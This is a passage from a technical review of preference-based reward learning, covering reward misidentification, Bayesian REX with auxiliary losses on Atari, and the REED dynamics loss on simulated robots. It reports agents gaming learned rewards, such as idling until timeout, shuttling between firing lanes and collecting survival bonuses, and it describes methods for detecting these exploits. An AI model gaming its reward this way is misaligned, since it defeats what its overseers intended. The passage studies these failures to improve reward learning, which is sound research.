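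More comparisons helped most in Feeding, where success rose from 6% to 44% to 60% as the number of comparisons went from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. Over the same range, success in Reacher rose from 4% to 5% to 10%, and in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3%. Larger networks brought steady gains only in Feeding, and only with the largest dataset. (The 97% success in the hidden-food experiment apparently came from such a network, which would explain why it is so much higher than the 60% here.) In Reacher, enlarging the network helped at first, but the largest network did worse than the smallest.

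A fourth task, HalfCheetah, shows that misidentification is not inevitable. A simulated animal must run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, which is one of the inputs. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward correctly scored the good policy above the policy trained on that learned reward. The trained policy still ran badly because reinforcement learning failed to find the better behavior that the learned reward favored.

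### Right on the recordings, wrong where the policy goes

Tien and colleagues measured the errors directly with EPIC distance, which is 0 when two rewards agree and 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. They measured it once on the data used for reward learning and once on the states and actions encountered during policy training.

| Reward model | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy data |
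|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Randomly chosen labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All causal features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the recordings, but essentially uncorrelated with it on the policy's data. The earlier reversal with noisy labels was small by comparison. When the food was hidden, the EPIC distance was already large on the recordings. EPIC can therefore detect a missing feature before anyone trains a policy, but it can fail to detect a reward that extrapolates wrongly unless the chosen data include the states where that reward fails.

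If the problem begins when the policy leaves the reward's training data, penalising that departure might help. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell reward-learning data from policy data, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the reward. They tried multiples from 0.01 to 10. None helped, and policies became worse, apparently because they learned to exploit the classifier as well as the reward. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, so it could not learn from the states where it was wrong. Developers compute the usual KL penalty for language models from the probabilities that the trained model and its reference model assign to the text. That penalty has no separate classifier to exploit, so this failure is only weak evidence about it.

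Fresh comparisons did not solve the problem either. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers repeatedly took ten recordings from the latest policy, labelled comparisons between them and with the old recordings, and continued training both networks. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policy was still poor. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons helped, but one small experiment can't show which details caused the different result.

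### The "scratched" indicator

In Itch Scratching, more data, larger networks, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that scratched. The true reward counts a scratch only when the tool touches the skin close enough to the itch, the point of contact has moved more than a set distance since the last contact, and the force stays below a limit. The reward model's input contained the quantities needed to check all three conditions, including the previous position and force, but the network had to learn to combine them.

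Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input, a "scratched" indicator for whether the robot has just made a valid scratch. The estimated divergence between reward-learning data and policy data fell from 15.6 to 8.6. They suspect that without the indicator, the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a recording rather than a rule in which each quantity matters only in a certain context. In the saliency maps, the gradient for each input hardly changed over time, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

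Training on preferences was therefore a poor way to learn a feature that the reward model could use well once it was supplied. This is the study's best reason to expect auxiliary losses to matter, because they could train an encoder to compute features that it fails to learn from comparisons. The study tested no auxiliary loss, however, and its indicator is a very generous substitute for one, because the researchers wrote it by hand, knowing that scratching was a term in the true reward. There is no obvious reason why any of the general-purpose losses in the previous section would train an encoder to compute this indicator. An encoder could reconstruct the input perfectly by copying positions and forces, without computing whether they amount to a scratch. Predicting the next state would require the feature only if a valid scratch changed what happened next.

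### Later experiments

Since Tien and colleagues presented their study at ICLR in 2023, researchers have found similar failures elsewhere. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* introduces six small grid worlds with deliberate spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent walks and calms when it stops. Most recordings end with the agent standing at the goal, so calm water predicts success, and a reward based on calm water is high wherever the agent stands still.

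The same paper proposes a remedy called IMPEC, which changes the comparisons but not the loss. It keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's weights and uses it to estimate which recording would be most informative to rank. A labeller then compares that recording with a few others to find its place in an ordered list. That place implies a comparison with every other recording in the list, so a few answers yield many labels.

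With 300 comparisons for each method, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a world with lava and from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty one. In two of the six worlds it made almost no difference. Each method had only five runs, and only one of the six improvements had a p-value below 0.05. The averages also combine runs that learned the real goal with runs that learned the spurious one. In a separate test, ordinary training failed in 6 of 25 runs and IMPEC in 2 of 25. Ordinary training became as consistent as IMPEC when it had 1,500 comparisons, five times as many.

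*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest later test of which feature a reward uses. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, and the researchers swapped the colours for testing. For picking up the cube, the accuracy of a reward model trained on positions and other state variables fell from 98% to 54%. The accuracy of one trained on images fell from 83% to 17%, which is far enough below chance to show that its reward mostly followed colour. The drop varied widely between tasks, and for pushing, the state-based model lost only about one percentage point.

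More comparisons of the same kind barely helped ordinary training, as one would expect when size and colour never separate. Hwang and colleagues instead attached a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turned the reason into a vector ψ, and they split the encoder's features φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Each part contributes a share of the reward. One loss trains the φ∥ share to explain the preference, and another penalises any difference between the two behaviours in the φ⊥ share. With two tasks trained together, this method raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 60% to 82% for state inputs and from 17% to 71% for images. Policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often.

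Hwang and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary preference loss and adding a second that predicts the preference from the features along ψ. This is close to an auxiliary loss, and it reached only 62% and 29%. The second loss may have encouraged the encoder to represent size without stopping the reward from using colour as well.

A reward can also look sound because the policy trained alongside it behaves well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards for HalfCheetah and trained new policies on them from scratch. When the original policy had trained longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better but the new policies did worse. Its recordings came mostly from good running, so the reward probably gave little guidance to a policy that couldn't yet run. In a small grid world, averaging five reward models removed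 the failure, because their false reward peaks were rarely in the same place.

Evidence from real robots is less controlled. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three current reward models with human judgements of robot videos. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl the robot had been told to avoid, yet all three models' scores kept rising. One of the models had learned mainly to predict how much of a successful demonstration had elapsed, a target much like that of the temporal distance loss. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy conclude that the models rely on signs of progress that merely correlate with success, but they infer this from examples and did not test it by varying those signs.

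### Why accuracy says so little about the policy

In language models, how closely accuracy tracks policy quality depends on which reward models one compares. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten models with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold reward for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used 13 existing reward models to train four language models, and the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Existing models differ in many more ways than label noise, which may explain the gap. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that scores on one popular benchmark are now typically above 90%, so small differences there may mean little.

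*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that reinforcement learning can be slow because the reward gives likely answers similar scores, a problem unrelated to spurious features. Accuracy doesn't capture this because it depends only on the order of the scores. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers. It also tests an artificial reward that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. Training on it improved true quality much more slowly than training on ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 for a measure that combined the two.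 The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward, which was included in the calculation. With longer training, an inaccurate reward can still lead to over-optimization.

An auxiliary loss may change both how widely the reward's scores spread and which features they depend on, so a better policy alone does not show that the reward uses better features.

Checking a reward model's reasons may be more informative than counting its correct verdicts. For reward models that write out their judgements, *R-Align* reports that a score based on both the verdict and the written reasoning correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks, far more strongly than accuracy alone. Such a check is harder to apply to the robot rewards, which output only a number. Even a sound written explanation may not describe the features that produced the verdict.

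## Atari games with four self-supervised losses

The "scratched" indicator showed how much a reward model can gain from a feature that it fails to learn from comparisons. Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), which learns rewards from ranked recordings of Atari games, uses general-purpose losses to try to supply such features. But its first version, in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), trained the encoder on comparisons only. In Beam Rider, where a spaceship shoots at approaching enemies, one policy trained on the resulting reward survived for 8,228 steps per game but scored only 879 points. A policy partly trained on the true score made 2,619 points in 2,963 steps. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings, and hoped that auxiliary losses would help. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference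 from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) added four such losses.

### How Bayesian REX learns a reward

For each of five games, the researchers took 12 recordings of mediocre play and ranked them by their true scores, which gives 66 comparisons. They hid the score and the number of lives, so the reward model could not simply read them off the screen. The encoder turns four successive greyscale frames into 64 features. Besides the ranking loss, which is a preference loss on short clips, it trains on four self-supervised losses, meaning losses whose targets come from the recordings themselves. Brown and colleagues give a reason for each:

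- Inverse dynamics makes the encoder represent the agent's own movement, which may be all that this loss requires.
- Forward dynamics adds information about short-term changes in the rest of the game.
- Temporal distance makes it represent long-term progress.
- A variational autoencoder, which reconstructs the frames, acts as a regulariser on the other losses because it tries to keep every aspect of the state.

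The section on families of losses gives their formulas. In this implementation, the forward loss predicts the next features rather than the next image, and repeats the prediction over five steps. Every loss except reconstruction has a single layer between the features and its prediction, to encourage features that a linear reward can use. Training minimises a weighted sum of all five losses, with weights the researchers tuned to balance them.

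They then freeze the encoder and discard everything on top of it. The preference labels therefore help shape the encoder, but later comparisons can change only the reward head, r(s) = w·φ(s).

The auxiliary losses trained on the same 12 recordings as the ranking loss, so the usual argument for a second loss, that unlabelled data is plentiful, doesn't apply. Each frame supplies many more training targets than a ranking does, but the auxiliary losses didn't expose the encoder to any new kinds of play.

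Instead of fitting one w, Bayesian REX estimates how probable each possible w is, given the comparisons:

P(w | comparisons) ∝ P(w) · Π exp(w·Φ_better) / (exp(w·Φ_better) + exp(w·Φ_worse)),

where Φ is the sum of the features over a whole recorded game, the product runs over all 66 comparisons, and w has length 1. A procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from this distribution. It repeatedly makes a small random change to w, keeps the change if the new w explains the comparisons better, and sometimes keeps it even if it explains them worse. Since the encoder is frozen, the computer needs to calculate each Φ only once, and 100,000 samples take about five minutes on a laptop.

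The researchers trained policies on the mean of the rewards sampled from this distribution and on the most probable reward, known as the MAP (maximum a posteriori) reward.

### What the ablation shows

Brown and colleagues also trained encoders on the ranking loss alone and on the four self-supervised losses alone to find out what the auxiliary losses contributed. Each cell below gives the average true score over 30 games for the policy trained on the mean reward, then for the policy trained on the MAP reward.

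| Game | Best recording | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 / 4,276 | 180 / 144 | 5,505 / 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390 / 410 | 360 / 367 | 391 / 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 / 479 | 0 / 0 | 488 / 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 / 671 | 674 / 683 | 735 / 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 / 1,396 | 391 / 396 | 1,119 / 961 |

The paper swaps the labels "mean" and "MAP" for the combined encoder between its main results and its ablation. The table here follows the main results because separate evaluations of the same policies in Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders agree with them, although a passage about Enduro uses the opposite labels. No similar evidence confirms the labels in the other two columns.

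Brown and colleagues conclude that the combination beats the ranking loss alone in three of the five games. With the labels as above, the combination does better in four games for the mean reward and in one for the MAP reward. If we average the two rewards, the combination is 41% better in Beam Rider, 28% worse in Space Invaders, 35% worse in Enduro, and almost the same in Breakout and Seaquest.

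The Enduro result also shows that a single score is weak evidence. In this racing game, one policy scored 488 and the other 135, although their rewards used the same encoder and were learned from the same comparisons. The paper reports how much scores varied between games played by one policy, but not how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

Beam Rider is the best case for the auxiliary losses, but even there other explanations are possible. The same paper tests two alternatives trained on comparisons without auxiliary losses. An average of five reward networks gave a policy that scored 5,925, and a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, gave one that scored 7,243. So the ranking loss can lead to scores at least as high without help. (The dropout version did much worse than Bayesian REX in the other four games.)

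In Beam Rider, a reward that contains no information about shooting does about as well. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), by Brown, Goo and Niekum, includes a baseline that gives a reward of 1 for every step survived. The best of its three training runs scored 5,584 in Beam Rider, 69 in Breakout, 0 in Enduro, 1 in Seaquest and 624 in Space Invaders. The Beam Rider gain could therefore come from encoding either shooting or survival better. The scores in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that the learned rewards encode something other than survival, but in those games the combined encoder had no consistent advantage over the ranking loss.

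The self-supervised encoder failed more clearly in Beam Rider and Enduro. Its reward head had the same 66 comparisons as the others, but the policies it produced were worse than the recordings. Either the four losses had discarded something the reward needed, or they had represented it too weakly for the reward head to learn it from so few comparisons. Nobody tried to decode the missing information from the features, so we can't tell which from the scores. In Breakout and Seaquest, the self-supervised features did nearly as well as the others.

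### Doing nothing for 99,994 steps

Brown and colleagues noticed that, among policies trained on the true score, better ones also lasted longer, so a reward that gave a small amount for every step would rank them well. To test for such a reward, they ran a policy that never acts. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, it survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps and scored no points. The table compares it with the weakest and strongest of four policies trained for different lengths of time on the true score.

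| Game and policy | True score | Steps | Mean predicted return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest | 481 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider, strongest | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Seaquest, weakest | 339 | 1,078 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| Seaquest, strongest | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

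Dividing the predicted returns by the number of steps shows that the two rewards fail in different ways. In Beam Rider, the idle policy earns an average of 0.001 per step and the strongest policy earns 0.019, so the reward does distinguish playing from waiting. The idle policy still gets a higher predicted return because its games last 34 times as long. In Seaquest, both policies earn an average of 0.025 per step, so the predicted return is little more than a count of steps.

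This follows from how the method fits the reward head. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both sums equally and doesn't affect the preference loss. But Bayesian REX fits w to whole games of different lengths. A constant of 0.01 gives a 2,000-step game a lead of 10 over a 1,000-step game, which makes the longer game the near-certain winner under the Bradley–Terry model. Where better games last longer, a survival bonus therefore explains the rankings well, and an auxiliary loss on the encoder doesn't make that bonus harder to learn.

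The policy trained on the mean reward in Seaquest scored 735 points in games of about 2,200 steps, so reinforcement learning did not find this exploit. That may be because it usually gives little weight to rewards thousands of steps away. We cannot count on it to miss such exploits, though. Using a related method, Brown, Goo and Niekum found that agents sometimes sat at the start screen to collect small rewards, until the researchers added recordings of doing nothing and ranked them last.

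### When a lower bound exposes an exploit

The last column of the table gives a lower bound on each policy's return, and this bound is the reason for estimating a whole distribution over w. For each sampled w, the predicted return of a policy is w·Φ, where Φ is now the policy's summed features, averaged over 100 games. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of these returns, so 95% of the sampled rewards give the policy at least that much. If the sampled rewards give very different returns for a kind of behaviour, the bound for a policy that behaves that way falls well below its mean return.

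In Beam Rider, the reward for an idle step is slightly positive in some samples and slightly negative in others. At the 5th percentile it is about −0.016, which adds up to −1,557 over 99,994 steps. This total is far below that of the weakest real policy, so the exploit is obvious.

In Seaquest, even the do-nothing policy's 5th percentile is strongly positive, because nearly all the sampled rewards score idling highly. This policy has the highest bound as well as the highest mean. The bound measures uncertainty about the reward, so it cannot reveal an error that every sampled reward shares.

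The lower bound gave a false alarm in Breakout. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401 points but had a bound of −370, while a policy that never released the ball scored 0 and had a bound of 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that the good policy looked risky because it broke layers of bricks that no recording had reached. This is a serious problem for detecting exploitation, because a policy that succeeds in an unfamiliar way can look like one that cheats.

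Adding more comparisons fixed both problems. In Seaquest, the researchers added one recording of 3,000 idle steps, ranked it last, and sampled w again. The predicted return for doing nothing fell from 2,472 to −322, while the predicted returns of the four real policies stayed positive. In Breakout, they added one game played by the successful policy, which they ranked first, and one played by the idle policy, which they ranked last. The successful policy's bound rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

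We learn more about the encoder from these corrections than from the ablation. The encoder stayed frozen, so its features must already have distinguished idling from playing. Before the correction, the reward did not use that distinction because fitting the original 66 comparisons did not require it. Tien and colleagues saw little benefit from fresh comparisons in a small experiment, but the researchers here knew which exploit to look for and ranked an example of it directly.

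If an encoder had discarded the relevant feature, sampling w would not help, because every sample uses the same φ. However many rewards were sampled, none would depend on that feature, so their variation would not reveal that it was missing. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only if the pre-training is good, the sampling works well and the preferences are accurate. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

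The ensemble of five networks avoids this weakness because each network learns its own features. It gave the do-nothing policy the lowest mean prediction in all five games. But in Seaquest and Breakout it also ranked the weakest real policy above the three better ones, so it may just have been penalising long games. Policies trained on its reward in Seaquest scored zero. Dropout instead overrated the do-nothing policy, giving it a lower bound of 10,479 in Seaquest and 3,912 in Breakout.

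### Shuttling between firing lanes

An earlier version of Bayesian REX, which Brown and colleagues describe as "trained without all of the auxiliary losses", led to a different exploit in Beam Rider. The policy alternated quickly between pressing left and right, which kept the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it could survive for a very long time. The quoted phrase could mean that this version lacked some of the losses or all of them.

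The researchers used the later reward to score 2,000 steps each from this policy, a policy trained on that reward, and a policy trained on the true score.

| Policy | True score | Mean predicted return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttles between lanes | 2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |
| Trained on the later learned reward | 649 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Trained on the true score | 2,135 | 36.7 | 19.5 |

The later reward correctly ranks the shuttling policy last. This is weak evidence that the added losses helped, because the shuttling policy was optimized against a different reward, and an exploit of one reward often fails on another. Nobody retrained the earlier reward several times to see how often the exploit appeared.

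The other two rows are more worrying, because the learned reward and the lower bound both score the reward's own policy well above one that earned three times as many points. All three segments have the same length, so survival time can't explain the error. A detector can therefore catch an old exploit and still miss what the current policy is doing wrong. By the check that Tien and colleagues used, this reward is misidentified, at least over those 2,000 steps.

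### How much of the reward is survival?

One of the researchers also recorded games played in deliberately odd ways. In some recordings of Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, the researcher avoids enemy fire without hitting anything. The researchers compared predictions for the whole recordings with predictions for only the first 600 steps, which removes the effect of length.

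| Recording | True score | Steps | Prediction, whole recording | Prediction, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
| Shoots every other column | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Fires without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Hides behind a barrier | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Misses on purpose | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 |

Over whole recordings, hiding and missing on purpose get more reward than two styles of play that hit aliens. With length held fixed, the three recordings with the most hits get the most reward, although two of them are in the wrong order. So the reward responds to something besides survival. But a player who hits nothing still collects 63% of what the good player collects in the same time, and can make up the difference by staying alive longer. With only one recording of each style, the exact percentages mean little.

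The results were better in two other games, where all the recordings of a game had the same length. In Beam Rider, the reward correctly ranked good play, bad play, pretending to fight, and seeking out enemy bullets. In Enduro, it ranked good driving highest and ramming other cars lowest.

A comparison with the 2019 version offers some support for the auxiliary losses. In Breakout, the older reward, trained on comparisons alone, gave about three times as much for an idle step as for a step of the strongest partly trained policy. With the auxiliary losses, an idle step still earned some reward, but less than half as much as a step of the corresponding policy. The two versions also differ in their networks and in how they constrain w, so the losses may not be responsible for the whole change.

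Videos of the features suggest what the encoder had learned. In Enduro, some features rose when the agent overtook a car and others fell when a car overtook it, and the game's score depends on these events. In Breakout, many features reversed as the game went on, so they tracked elapsed time. In Space Invaders, the reconstructed image showed the aliens but omitted the player's ship. Brown and colleagues think the features probably still encoded the ship's position, since inverse dynamics requires it. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) shows a similar omission without auxiliary losses, in an attention map for a reward trained on comparisons alone that highlights the barriers but not the ship. These observations come from examples, and no one altered the features to see whether the reward changed.

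The temporal distance loss would be expected to produce clock-like features such as those in Breakout. It may have strengthened the feature that makes survival easy to reward, even as the other losses helped the encoder represent overtaking or broken bricks. Alternatively, the ranking loss alone may have produced the clock-like features. Brown and colleagues always added or removed the four losses together, so their experiments cannot separate these possibilities or show which loss caused the gain in Beam Rider or the decline in Space Invaders.

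## Simulated robots with a dynamics loss

REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) adds a single auxiliary loss to preference learning, so its results are easier to interpret than those of the Atari experiments, which added four at once. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) introduced the method, and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested it on images, with more controls. The motivation is that people probably judge outcomes, whereas the usual reward model scores each state-action pair separately and doesn't represent what the action leads to.

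### How REED trains the encoder

One small network, f, encodes the state s_t, and another encodes the action u_t. A third combines their outputs into features z_t, and a linear layer g predicts the next state's features from z_t. The researchers kept g simple so that z_t has to contain the information needed to make the prediction. They encode states separately from actions because f also produces the prediction target. If the target included the next action, the reward would depend on the policy.

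A further layer h projects the prediction and the target into a smaller space:

ŷ = h(g(z_t)), y = h(f(s_{t+1})).

(In the distillation version, the prediction passes through one more linear layer.) The distillation version of the loss asks only that the two point in the same direction:

L_dist = −cos(ŷ, y).

The contrastive version asks that y match its own prediction better than it matches the predictions ŷ_k for other moments in the training batch:

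L_con = −log [ exp(cos(ŷ, y)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(ŷ_k, y)/τ) ].

Both versions hold y fixed during each update, so the gradient reaches the encoder only through the prediction.

REED builds on PEBBLE, a method in which the policy first explores without any reward and then alternates between collecting labels and training. In the walker-walk task, a round of reward learning takes place every 20,000 steps. Each round begins by training the encoder with the dynamics loss on every transition the policy has stored. REED then selects the pairs of clips on which its three reward networks, each with a linear reward head on z_t, disagree most. A simulated labeller compares the clips in each pair using the true reward, and the preference loss trains the reward networks on these labels. Because REED alternates between the two losses instead of adding them, the learning rate and number of passes control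 their balance in place of the weight λ.

Fifty comparisons, each between two 50-step clips, cover at most 5,000 steps, or 1% of the 500,000 steps in a walker-walk run. The dynamics loss can also be computed on the other 99%, whereas the losses in Bayesian REX were computed only on the ranked recordings.

### Returns with few labels

The table shows the policy's true return as a fraction of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs. Metcalf and colleagues average this ratio over all of training, so it reflects both how fast the policy learns and how well it performs at the end. The first three tasks are locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The last two are manipulation tasks from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole.

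| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With distillation loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button-press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 |
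| Sweep-into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |

The main table of the 2024 paper gives 0.31 for contrastive REED on quadruped-walk with 50 labels, which would make it worse than the baseline. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's appendix and the 2022 version both give 0.83. The main table lists 0.83, with the same standard deviation, under a competing method, Meta-Reward-Net, so the two entries may have been swapped.

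The gains in locomotion are large when labels are scarce. Metcalf and colleagues say that 50 labels with REED match 500 without it. That is true of quadruped-walk, but the results with 50 labels are somewhat lower on walker-walk (0.66 against 0.74) and cheetah-run (0.70 against 0.86).

The benefit also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With PrefPPO, an alternative to PEBBLE, REED still helped on quadruped-walk, but on walker-walk with 200 labels it lowered the ratio from 0.93 to about 0.8. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to PrefPPO's slow learning, which produces less varied transitions for the dynamics loss.

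They also say the benefit is especially large when some labels are wrong, but their results are mixed. On quadruped-walk with 500 labels, the contrastive loss raised the ratio by 0.54 when the labels were perfect and by only 0.16 when 10% were wrong. This makes sense if the dynamics loss supplies useful features but the labels still determine how the reward head weights them.

### Why the encoder collapses when observations look alike

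The distillation loss failed in the two manipulation tasks because of representation collapse. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the encoder learned to give the same output for every state and to ignore the action. A reward head on these features gives every clip the same score, so it predicts each preference with probability 0.5. This failure would be obvious from held-out accuracy, unlike most reward failures.

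MetaWorld observations list the positions of the gripper and the objects, most of which change slowly. The average cosine similarity between stored observations was 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. If the features start out about as similar as the observations, a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the average direction has an average cosine of √0.9 ≈ 0.95 with its target, which gives a loss of −0.95. The lowest possible loss is −1, so learning what the actions do could improve the loss by only 0.05. The encoder can get the same improvement by making all states look even more alike, and the loss does not penalise this collapse. Holding the target fixed makes collapse less likely in many applications, but it did not prevent it here.

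A constant encoder gives every candidate the same score, so its contrastive loss is log K for K candidates, far from the minimum. Metcalf and colleagues also set the temperature τ to 0.005, so a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies a candidate's weight by e² ≈ 7. This makes the loss sensitive to differences between even nearly identical states.

However, the contrastive loss also allows a shortcut. Metcalf and colleagues (2022) point out that the goal's position differs between episodes, so an encoder can find the right candidate by attending to the goal. Encoders took the same shortcut with the walls in Sokoban. The goal does matter to the true reward here, but its position alone does not determine how close the object is to it.

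Distillation did not collapse with image inputs, whose average similarity was 0.7. This supports the explanation, but the image version also had normalisation layers and, in MetaWorld, predicted five steps ahead instead of one.

A milder problem appeared in sweep-into, where applying the dynamics loss too often caused overfitting to that loss and made the preference predictions less accurate. The researchers found it best to apply it only at every fifth reward update. The two losses can therefore conflict even when the encoder has not collapsed.

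### Dynamics, extra data or a different network

REED changes the architecture of the reward model as well as its loss, because the original PEBBLE network does not encode states and actions separately. Metcalf and colleagues tested the new architecture without the dynamics loss and concluded that it does not meaningfully affect performance. Their results support this for locomotion but not for manipulation:

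| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | New architecture only | New architecture and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Quadruped-walk | 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Button-press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Sweep-into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

With perfect labels, the architecture alone did better than the full method in six of the eight manipulation conditions (two tasks, each with four amounts of labels), tied in one and did worse in one. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they give no reason to credit the dynamics loss with the gains in manipulation. In locomotion, the architecture clearly does not explain the gains, though the architecture-only control was not run with 50 labels, the condition that produced the headline result.

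Another possible explanation is that any auxiliary loss would help if it trained the encoder on all the stored data. To test this, the researchers replaced the dynamics loss with an image augmentation loss, which matches the features of an image to those of a slightly altered, cropped copy. This loss uses the stored images but not the actions or the order of events. The table gives averages over five label counts, from 50 to 1,000, with images as input.

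| Task | PEBBLE | With augmentation loss | With distillation dynamics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The augmentation loss achieved about a third of REED's gain on walker-walk and 60% of it on quadruped-walk. Returns on cheetah-run were too low for the comparison to mean much. With 50 labels on walker-walk, the augmentation loss gave no improvement, while REED raised the baseline from 0.06 to 0.18. So some of REED's benefit probably comes from training on more observations, and some from predicting what happens next.

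The size of each part is uncertain because augmentation may be a weak comparison. Cropping shifts the apparent position of the body, so the augmentation loss trains the encoder to ignore position, which could matter to the reward. SURF, a competing method, instead has the reward model label unlabelled clips and then train on those labels. On walker-walk with 50 labels and no images, SURF reached 0.47, more than half the way from PEBBLE's 0.21 to REED's 0.66.

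Two experiments that Metcalf and colleagues did not run would better separate the explanations. One would apply the dynamics loss only to the labelled clips, which would remove the extra data. The other would use all the data but shuffle the actions, so that the encoder could not learn what each action does. REED may also improve the labels themselves, because the dynamics loss trains the encoder before the reward networks select which clips to compare. Using a fixed set of comparisons would have ruled this out.

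### Training a new policy on the finished reward

Metcalf and colleagues froze some of their rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch, the kind of test that McKinney and colleagues recommend.

On quadruped-walk, the new policies did at least as well as the original ones when the reward came from REED with 200 or more labels. Above 200 labels, they learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. On walker-walk, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the originals, with or without REED. The researchers take this as a sign that both kinds of reward had overfitted to their training transitions. Overall, the REED rewards led to better new policies than the PEBBLE rewards did.

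This is better evidence about the reward than the original returns, but a reward can be easier to learn from without being more accurate, for example if it gives useful feedback earlier in a movement. Training length also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran the same kind of test on rewards it had repaired using preferences. New policies were close to optimal in three environments, but in one of them, a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

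Metcalf and colleagues also measured how much the predicted reward for a given transition changed from one update to the next. It changed less under REED when there were few labels, but there was little difference with 500 or more labels. A stable reward gives the policy a steadier target, so REED could improve returns without making the reward depend on better features.

The six simulated labellers made different kinds of mistakes, but none of the experiments planted a spurious feature in the inputs that correlated with reward in training but not in testing. The locomotion tasks also favour a forward loss, because the true reward depends mainly on posture and speed, which the agent controls and which help to predict the next state. Nobody decoded the features, changed one input at a time or measured the distance between the learned and true rewards.

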